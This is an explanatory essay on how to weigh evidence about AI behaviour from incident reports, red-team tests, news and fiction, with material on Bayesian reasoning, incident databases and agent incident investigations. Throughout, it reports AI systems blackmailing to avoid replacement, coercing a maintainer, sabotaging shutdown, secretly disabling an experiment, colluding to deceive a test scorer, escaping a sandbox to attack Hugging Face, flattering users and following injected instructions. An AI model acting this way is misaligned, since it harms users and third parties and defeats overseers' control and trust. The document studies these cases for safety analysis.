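# Weighing evidence about AI behaviour from incident reports, red-team findings and fiction

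## What evidence about AI behaviour can be evidence for

People judge how AI systems behave, and how dangerous they are, from very different kinds of material, each of which supports some conclusions well and others hardly at all. An incident report is an account of an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted outside what its operators allowed. A red-team finding is a result from testers who deliberately search for bad behaviour in a system. These testers often place a model in a constructed scenario, an invented situation such as a fictional company with fictional emails, to see what it does. Users publish accounts of strange exchanges with models, and models produce text about their own conduct when asked. Novels and films supply fictional evidence, meaning invented events that people use, openly or not, as if they were observations of the world.

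The same behaviour can reach a reader by several of these routes. One example is an AI system threatening a person to avoid replacement. NDTV's *This AI Model "Was Ready To Kill Someone"* (2026) reported it as news after a conference video resurfaced in which a policy chief at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said yes when asked whether Claude had been ready to kill. The underlying source was a test write-up from the year before, in which Anthropic described models that blackmailed an executive at a fictional company to stop their replacement, after the testers had deliberately removed their other options. A novelist could tell much the same story about a ship's computer that threatens an engineer.

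These versions differ in what a reader can check. Anthropic released its code, so others can rerun the test. NDTV mentioned the fictional emails in the body of its story but not in the headline, while Fortune (2025) quoted the researchers' caveat that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". The novel does not report an observation, even if its engineer is plausible. Both news stories are based on the same experiments, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence.

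### Five claims

Someone who cites the threat could be arguing for any of these:

1. An AI system can do this, under at least one set of conditions.
2. It tends to do this in certain conditions, for instance when a threat is the only way left to reach its goal.
3. It does this at some rate in ordinary use, such as once in so many conversations or agent tasks.
4. A given cause produces the behaviour, such as a type of text in the training data.
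5. Future systems will do it.

One genuine case is enough to show that a system can do something. Researchers sometimes say explicitly that this is all they are trying to show. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, quotes the team behind a simulated stock-trading test, who offered their single example as "an existence proof" and said they were drawing no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was in practice.

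What a case is evidence for depends on where it occurred and exactly what happened. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects transcripts (recorded sequences of a model's inputs, outputs and actions) that users had shared online, partly to prove that behaviours known from experiments also occur in deployed systems. Its highest-scoring case is the nearest real event to the blackmail story. A volunteer maintainer of the Python library matplotlib describes the case in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). After he rejected an AI agent's code, it published an attack on his character. On his account, the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the change. Nobody had threatened to replace it. The event therefore supports the claim that a deployed agent can try to coerce a person, but it is not evidence for or against the narrower claim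 that an agent can do so to avoid being replaced.

Existence claims also conflate capability with propensity, which evaluators treat separately. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical account in which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Propensity is a system's tendency to choose a behaviour in given conditions. Summerfield and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing which commands would work, and another that might block a shutdown competently, but only when a tester instructs it to. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes propensities as "systematic tendencies in model behaviour" and presents tests in which systems of similar capability performed predictably differently because their propensities differed.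 The distinction matters more as systems improve. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues for measuring propensities because lack of ability will prevent fewer and fewer dangerous behaviours.

A single blackmail transcript provides a little evidence about both capability and propensity. It shows that the system could compose the message and did so under one set of conditions. Judging whether the threat would have worked on a real executive requires further evidence about capability, and only repeated runs can establish the system's propensity, meaning how often it would write the threat again.

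A claim about propensity therefore needs to state its conditions. In *Position*, a paper on the standards of misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) frame such a claim as the rate at which a behaviour occurs in a specified setting, under a specified scoring method. The scoring method affects the rate. When they re-scored identical outputs with different settings of an automated judge, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

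To get from propensity to rate in use, we also need to know how often the conditions arise. If a system makes threats in nine out of ten runs of a scenario, but the scenario never occurs in a real office, those threats add nothing to the rate in use. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the blackmail experiment reveals relatively little about either propensity or real-world prevalence. They are right about prevalence, but their conclusion about propensity seems too harsh, since repeated runs do measure a tendency in the conditions that the testers wrote.

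To support a causal claim, according to Gupta and colleagues, researchers have to go beyond correlation by changing the supposed cause, showing that the behaviour changes with it, and testing rival explanations. News coverage tends to drop this requirement. For example, The Insider ran a Russian story headlined *AI-модель Claude пыталась шантажировать разработчиков, обучившись на научной фантастике* (roughly, "AI model Claude tried to blackmail developers after learning from science fiction"). The headline presents the cause as settled, but in the article Anthropic offers stories about evil, self-preserving AI only as a possible cause.

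The record so far does not support simple extrapolation to future systems in either direction. A forecast also needs some reason to think that whatever produced a behaviour will survive the next round of training. Anthropic expected in 2025 that the risk of such situations would grow as people deployed AI at larger scale. Summerfield and colleagues answer that nobody knows whether propensity and capability rise together as models grow. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, and according to The Insider the company no longer sees blackmail in testing from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards. But Lynch and colleagues, some of whom ran the earlier tests, looked for other failures in newer models and found them, including an agent that secretly disabled an experiment it had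 objected to.

### How far evidence should move belief

The likelihood ratio makes these differences precise. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is useless for that claim, and a large ratio means strong support. The idea belongs to the Bayesian approach to evidence, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, is the kind of inductive logic that epistemologists and logicians have studied most widely in recent years. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating:

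odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Testers search hundreds of scenarios and find one case in which a model blackmails somebody. Consider first the claim that the model can do this. Suppose that a reader gave it a 30% chance beforehand (the prior). If the claim is true, a search this wide would very probably turn up a case, say with probability 0.95. If it is false, the finding must be some kind of mistake, such as a misread transcript, with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 95, and the new belief is

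(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.285 / 0.292 ≈ 98%

Now take the claim that the model does this in more than 1 in 10,000 ordinary sessions, with a prior of 10%. If that is true, the testers again find a case with probability 0.95. But if it is false they probably find one anyway, because they are searching through situations designed to bring the behaviour out, and a model that almost never blackmails anyone in ordinary use may still do so in one of several hundred such situations. Put that probability at 0.80. The ratio is then about 1.19, and

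(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.095 / 0.815 ≈ 12%

The same transcript makes one claim nearly certain and barely changes the probability of the other. The 0.80 is invented, but determined searchers do find many exploits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 production AI systems.

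A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. On the figures above, it would lower belief in the existence claim from 30% to about 2%, but only because 0.95 describes a search that almost never misses. If the search would catch the behaviour just half the time, finding nothing would lower belief only to about 18%. The Singapore Consensus holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful behaviour, and that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible.

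A claim at 12% still deserves attention. Gupta and colleagues consider the objection that waiting for good evidence is itself reckless when the possible harm is catastrophic, and they concede that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent. They answer that behavioural evidence alone can already justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but that nobody should describe an uncertain result as settled. Summerfield and colleagues also refuse to lower the bar for belief when the stakes are high, arguing that this breeds groupthink. The stakes should affect the decision about what to do, but not either half of the likelihood ratio.

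### Selection effects

The result was weak evidence about ordinary use because of how the testers looked for blackmail. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when something related to what we want to know filters the cases we see. Suppose instead that the testers had drawn 100 ordinary sessions at random and found blackmail among them, perhaps in an identical transcript, with no doubt about the record. Their chance of finding blackmail would have been roughly 9.5% if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, and about 0.1% if it were 1 in 100,000. If those two rates stand for "true" and "false", the ratio is about 95, which raises the prior of 10% to about 91%.

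Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they searched for interesting failures and tailored details of the scenarios to the particular models they were iterating against. A low failure rate for another model may therefore mean only that they didn't find a version of the scenario in which it would fail. Incident reports are selected differently. AI incident databases draw heavily on the press, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue probably favours novel, emotive or deadly events over technical ones.

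The effect is much older than AI. In a history of attempts to teach apes language, Summerfield and colleagues recall that the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers had picked this striking example from a huge amount of signing without asking how many apt pairs chance alone would produce. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented and counted every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers.

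### Four questions to put to any source

How a case came to our notice determines which likelihood ratio applies, so we need to know this before we judge how alarming the case is. It helps to know how many scenarios, conversations or posts someone searched to find it, and what they were looking for.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list ways a shared transcript can mislead: someone may have doctored it, the user may exaggerate what happened, an ordinary error may look like scheming, or an experiment may be mistaken for real use. They trust public share links over screenshots because users cannot alter the text behind a link, though a screenshot may capture agent activity that no chat link contains. Sometimes there is no public record at all, as with the much-repeated story that OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker on the site TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out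 bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, and that without the prompts and transcript, outsiders cannot tell what hints the model received.

Gupta and colleagues note that ambiguous instructions, role-play, a trained habit of finishing the task, or a real internal goal can all produce the same surface behaviour. In one well-known experiment, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and a follow-up traced much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and incentives to complete the task. The experimenter can also cause the behaviour. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to his trainer's breathing. An AI model may also act differently because of evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is probably being tested. The chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can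 help to distinguish between explanations, but researchers dispute how faithfully it reflects the process behind the answer.

When a source gains from a report, we are more likely to hear it even if the claim is false. This lowers the likelihood ratio, though the report may still be true. Summerfield and colleagues observe that a small, close community with strong prior worries about AI writes most of the papers on scheming, and that the press covers them with fanfare. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend more investment in the kind of monitoring they have just introduced. Anthropic had little commercial reason to invent blackmail by its own model, though a reputation for candour can help a company that sells itself on safety. Its later statement that the behaviour has disappeared from its tests serves its interests more clearly, so an outside replication would add more to that statement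 than to the original finding.

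## Incident databases and what their counts show

Most published counts of AI incidents come from databases that people or software compile from the news. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue with human editors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which screens news articles automatically. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two when the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218. The monitor also listed 5,312 hazards, events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

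### How cases get into a database

According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, the AI Incident Database (AIID) began with a web search. A research assistant took key words from an existing set of links, searched Google for them, and read the relevant results on the first three pages, leaving out cases that were hypothetical or academic, or that had caused no real harm. US law requires the aviation industry to report accidents and incidents, but no comparable law covered AI, so the project describes its contents as "public incidents" rather than all the incidents known to the industry.

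Today the AIID relies on submissions. Mengesha and colleagues corresponded with contributors and learned that most work passively, sending in an article about an incident when they happen to read one. Of 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people, so the reading habits of a small group strongly influence what the database contains. Editors then decide whether each submission describes a distinct incident.

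The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news platform, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit or retrospective that appears months after the event can enter as a new incident. The monitor also picks up what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, which are articles about a pattern or trend rather than one event.

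These choices affect any study that uses the data. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor and only 47 from the AIID. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged both databases with a third, the AIAAIC repository. After removing duplicates and checking that harm had occurred, they had 9,001 incidents, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed some months earlier.

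Even if a database included every incident, it would not be obvious what to count. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record this as one incident or as one per family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended. Chatbots raise the same problem, because one fault can recur in thousands of conversations. The number of entries in a database therefore does not measure the number of harms, even among those it covers.

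### What happens before a harm is counted

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its appearance in a database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

Incident databases miss harms that are slow or spread thinly, because people don't detect them. If a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes, each applicant sees only their own refusal, so nobody notices the pattern. Databases also miss harms that victims notice but don't attribute to AI. Someone taken in by a convincing fake video, for example, has no reason to report it as an AI incident. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, and only about 4,400 of them mentioned AI. Mengesha and colleagues think the true share is higher, since about 62,000 of the complaints concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with synthetic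 media.

The incident must also leave a lasting record. A regulator will investigate a fatal crash involving a driverless car and keep a file on it, but in an unregulated field there may be no institution responsible for keeping records. Somebody then has to disclose the record. Governments suppress some terrorism cases for security reasons, companies have commercial reasons for silence, and victims often tell no one in authority. In older US surveys that Mengesha and colleagues cite, about 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

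Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described in filings to US investors. For half of the 1,901 incidents they could match, the company had never disclosed that type of risk, before or after the event. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem. Disclosure under US securities law depends on what a reasonable investor would want to know, so a harm to outsiders enters a filing only if it might cost the company money.

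An incident enters a database only if a contributor or a news platform picks up the report, which favours stories in English. The incident also has to fit the database's definition. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts near harms, such as a driverless car running a red light without hitting anyone, but an agent that deceives its user to no effect may not qualify.

These losses multiply. If each filter let half of the cases through, about 1 harm in 64 would reach the database. In practice, the proportion varies enormously by type of harm. A shocking chatbot reply to an American teenager has a good chance of reaching the database and the credit-scoring model has almost none, so we can't infer which harms are most common from the mix of cases. Jiao and colleagues accordingly describe their results as what is prevalent in public reporting. A well-documented entry is still good support for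 an existence claim, and several can set a minimum for the number of harms if they describe separate events.

### Why a rising count is ambiguous

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, such as conversations or miles driven. In this invented example, a company's assistant becomes much more popular and also safer:

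| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 40 million |
| Harms per million sessions | 40 | 20 |
| Harms that occur | 400 | 800 |
| Share that reaches the database | 5% | 5% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 40 |

Suppose the number of recorded incidents involving an assistant rises from 20 to 40. This could happen if use quadrupled while harm per use halved. It could also happen if the assistant and its use stayed the same but journalists became twice as interested in it, or if use stayed flat and the assistant became twice as dangerous. Unless we know something about how much the assistant is used and how incidents are reported, the doubling has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that the assistant has become more dangerous.

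US data on driverless cars show the same pattern. Manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million to about 187 million miles over the same period. The count therefore nearly doubled, while the rate fell from around 9.4 to around 5.4 incidents per million miles.

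The mileage for 2025 is the weak part of this calculation. It is extrapolated from figures for Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. If 68% is right, the industry drove only about 137 million miles in 2025, and the rate still fell, to about 7.5. The case is persuasive because the legal duty to report makes a large change in the share of incidents that gets recorded less likely, a safeguard that news-based databases lack.

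### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure. The analyst begins with a monitoring question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the event to be counted and the timeframe: "Among [subjects] that [have this opportunity], how many [events] per [period]?" The analyst must therefore decide at the outset whether, for example, to count suicide attempts or only deaths, and whether to include everyone or only teenagers.

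The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in each of two periods, using the best evidence available. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as the crash reports, is best. Without it, the analyst combines partial sources into an estimate or, if those are lacking too, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than two orders of magnitude, the analyst abstains. Incident databases usually supply only a lower bound on total harm, since the true figure cannot be less than the harm already recorded.

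To get the trend in harm per exposure, the analyst divides the growth in harm by the growth in exposure. If harm doubles while exposure quadruples, as in the invented example, the result is 0.5. Mengesha and colleagues give the four combinations of trends these names:

- Escalating: exposure and harm per exposure are both rising.
- Mitigating: exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling.
- Concentrating: exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising.
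- Receding: both are falling.

A question is unclassifiable if the evidence cannot establish any of the trends. To allow for error, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value probably lies between half and double the estimate. A simulation then draws many values from these ranges and calculates how much weight each category receives.

In a comparison of two periods, a constant bias cancels out. If a database misses 95% of cases in both years, the ratio between the years is still correct. But the comparison is unreliable if the bias changes, and for AI it may well have changed, given how much press attention the subject now attracts.

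Mengesha and colleagues decline to reach a judgement in three of their worked cases. One concerns wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition system misidentified someone. The harm count from the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose from 6 in 2022 to between 15 and 71 in 2024, and a journalist using only the AIID could have reported a sharp increase. But the American Civil Liberties Union's list has two documented cases for each of those years. Nobody has a full inventory of how often state and local police use the technology.

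### The self-harm case

Their main example concerns chatbots and self-harm. The monitoring question is how many conversations per year, in 2024 and 2025, involved a US user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and an AI system that encouraged these or failed to discourage them.

A language model searched the AIID for matching incidents and estimated how many harms each one involved. It found 2 full matches for 2024, with an estimated 2 harms in total, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025. Taken at face value, these estimates show at least a 5,000-fold increase in harms.

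Both matches for 2024 were individual suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were safety tests in which testers elicited bad responses, so they were closer to red-team findings than to incidents. The remaining three were composite narratives: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm.

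The OpenAI statement and the persona assessment account for nearly all of the increase and for the width of the range. The OpenAI figure counts users who show signs of suicidal thoughts, which is the opportunity for harm in the monitoring question. The harm is a bad response by the chatbot, which the figure doesn't measure, so the software appears to have counted exposure as harm.

The OECD monitor's raw counts were no better. It returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed composite narratives and duplicates, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025, with four people harmed.

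The published algorithm abstains from reporting a trend if either period has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 has only two in the AIID, so the AIID matches should not have produced a trend. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless describe the database figures as "directionally consistent" with their main estimate. This overstates the support the figures provide, though the main estimate does not depend on them.

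That estimate comes mostly from OpenAI's own data. The company reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to an estimate of all US chatbot users to get about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's evaluations of its models on difficult conversations about suicide to infer that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gives roughly 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

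Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of about 3. Dividing harm by exposure gives about 0.57, so harm per conversation fell by more than 40%. (The paper prints the division upside down and gives 0.55, but the conclusion is the same.) Mengesha and colleagues classify the case as Mitigating with medium confidence. The simulation gives that category a weight of 58.6%, against 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating.

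Chatbots probably became safer per conversation while the total number of bad conversations grew. But the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's failure rate, so dividing harm by exposure leaves only the failure rate. The finding that chatbots became safer is therefore OpenAI's finding about its own models, extended to every other company's. The simulation obscures this by treating the harm and exposure estimates as independent. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the extension is risky, because most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to companion platforms such as Character.AI, and OpenAI's data do not describe those platforms. The classification is reasonable for ChatGPT if OpenAI's tests are sound, but much weaker for the products that cause most concern.

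### What aviation and drug safety do with reports

Reports in older safety systems are also incomplete and biased, yet they are very useful. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine US industries. In aviation, the regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for employees such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. The programmes are meant to identify hazards, and Wei and Heim note that this aim conflicts with punishing those responsible, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer a report. Confidentiality helps by reducing that fear.

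A confidential report can show that two runway signs are easy to confuse, and one such report may be enough to justify changing them. But the number of reports doesn't reliably show how often pilots confuse the signs. If the number doubles, pilots may be confusing the signs more often, or they may have come to trust the programme and so report more often.

Drug regulators use reports of side effects in a similar way. They often check whether a side effect makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs. If 5% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 1% for other drugs, the drug may be harming the liver, and the difference justifies a proper study. It does not mean that 5% of patients suffer liver damage, since patients who had no problems sent no reports. To measure the risk, researchers have to follow a known number of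 patients.

This limitation comes from incomplete coverage, which can improve. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At least ten other systems supplement the main one. With that much coverage, the count is close to the true number of collisions, and dividing it by the number of flights gives a usable rate. The coverage of AI incident databases is far closer to that of the drug reports. News of individual suicides after long chatbot conversations signalled that something needed investigation, but only the companies had the data needed to estimate how often it happened. Mengesha and colleagues likewise recommend surveys and platform data for harms too private or diffuse to produce individual reports.

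### An incident that its developer did not disclose

A 2026 episode involving OpenAI's agents showed how much can depend on which incidents are disclosed. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), agents working on timed web-search tasks began writing to DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, on 24 May. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents left roughly 17,000 posts, in which they shared answers and methods for escaping their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them.

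A moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting it. On 21 June, someone using an address on OpenAI's network browsed the site as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. This suggests that people at OpenAI knew about the activity by then. The public learned of it about eleven weeks later, on 4 September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report. They had reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

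A moderator had noticed the harm to the wiki and was cleaning it up, and a record survived by luck. But the episode could not have entered a news-based database until outsiders went looking for it. OpenAI said it had treated misalignment (behaviour at odds with what a developer intends) as a research question, to be covered in technical publications, whereas it had handled July's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed it. So the company had two channels that summer, with very different chances of producing a public report. The day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour within weeks. It said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for such reporting.

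### What developers have to report

US government agencies have since proposed a vocabulary for such events. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for developers who train and test advanced agents. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order required them to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

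National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. It defines a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident, although the risk of one was imminent or an operator could reasonably have foreseen it. "Uninstructed" here means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so it is not a control incident if an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page.

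A control incident is defined by the breach of a limit, while the AIID and OECD definitions depend on actual or potential harm. The wiki episode would very probably qualify as a control incident even if nobody had been hurt. So would the unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs at the UK AI Security Institute. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that investigators found no harm from those actions. A chatbot's failure to discourage a suicidal user probably would not qualify. Counts of control incidents and AIID entries would therefore measure different things, and comparing them would be of little use. An action is a control incident only if no adversary caused it, so an operator also has to establish why an agent acted before classifying the event.

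The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask developers to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the National Security Agency, and details with the public "where appropriate", as early as feasible.

Binding rules exist elsewhere, but most of them will add little to public counts. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the rules as of May 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential impact report them to the EU's AI Office. No body has a mandate to combine or publish these reports, and the definition of "serious" leaves out many harms that an ordinary reader would include. California's law on frontier AI, and New York's from 2027, apply to a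 few developers, cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events, and don't require public disclosure either. Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with AI-specific reporting duties, but Wei and Heim include China, where a 2023 regulation requires companies to report illegal content to the government.

A regulator that receives these reports may soon have better data than any researcher. The driverless-car figures are exceptional because the crash reports are compulsory and public, so outsiders could look for a denominator to turn the counts into rates.

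Late disclosure also lowers counts for recent months. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that four developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour in training or testing between July and October 2026, while his tally is over 80. His company sells security, so the higher figure needs checking. He is more specific about delays. He writes that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model. The software that Mengesha and colleagues built allows three months for late reports before it treats a period as complete. The Google case would have missed that deadline, and an analyst who counted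 even sooner could mistake reporting delays for a fall in incidents.

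## Investigations of single incidents

A database entry usually records that something went wrong and who was harmed. Investigators examine a single incident in depth. With good records, they can establish that it happened, the order of events and sometimes the cause.

### When one case is enough

Doctors have long published case reports, which describe what happened to a single patient. Most can only raise a suspicion, because a patient who gets a rash after taking a new drug might have got it anyway. Jeffrey Aronson and Manfred Hauben, in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (2006), argued that some reports of harm from drugs need no further confirmation. If chemical analysis shows that a patient's kidney stone consists of a drug they were taking, doctors don't need a clinical trial to establish that the drug caused it. The same is true if a patient develops an infection from an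 organism that the medicine contained. In these cases the harm carries a trace that hardly any other cause could have left, so the likelihood ratio is very large. But a single case doesn't show how many other patients the drug will harm in the same way.

When there is no such trace, a doctor may stop the drug, wait for the symptom to clear and cautiously give the drug again. If the symptom returns, it is much less likely to be a coincidence.

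Both methods have counterparts for AI. A log can show which agent issued which command, and researchers can rerun a model many times under slightly different conditions, which no doctor could do with a patient. But usually only the developer has the log and the model.

### What an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators look for a chain of causes. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups:

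- System factors come from development. They include the training data, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a misleading web page.
- Cognitive errors are observable faults in how an agent notices, understands, decides or acts. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

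Suppose an agent reads a web page that contains hidden instructions and then sends a user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, the scaffolding's failure to filter it is a system factor, and the agent makes a cognitive error when it treats the hidden text as a request from the user. Each of these suggests a different fix, which a different company would often have to make.

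To find out which factors applied, investigators need activity logs, system details and information about tools. The logs should cover all inputs and outputs of the model and the scaffolding, including the chain of thought. System details include the exact version, its settings and a record of recent changes. In severe cases, investigators may also need access to the model itself to reconstruct the event. Information about tools covers what the agent could do with each one, how it got access, what errors occurred and what state the tool was in. A shopping agent's log might omit part of that state, such as what was already in the basket.

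Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the version, basic facts about the tools and redacted logs, and that developers keep the rest of this information for investigators who ask. This works only if developers keep the information long enough for investigators to request it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic deleted most inputs and outputs after 30 days, and some customers had agreements under which the developer stored nothing.

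The EchoLeak case shows why investigators need these records. Researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Using the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could identify the email as a contextual factor, but they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

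Even investigators with full access may not find the cause of an incident. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025, the company could only hypothesize that several changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, caused the problem in combination.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

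The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and together they made up more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration between agents, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public.

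In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the specified way. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for the others in a software repository they all used, and it asked for help.

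Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But according to their chains of thought, they expected the scorer, the software that grades the test, to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to deceive the scorer, and some looked to Hugging Face for clues about it. One posted working credentials for the site on 10 July. The next day, another became able to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack. Many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

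The agents expected a check on how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI's version of the test had none, so any of them could have submitted the calculated flag and received full marks. The researchers could not have learned this from the transcripts, which recorded only what the agents expected. They needed to know how OpenAI had set up the test, which is the kind of system detail that Ezell and colleagues have in mind.

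### How METR checked its findings

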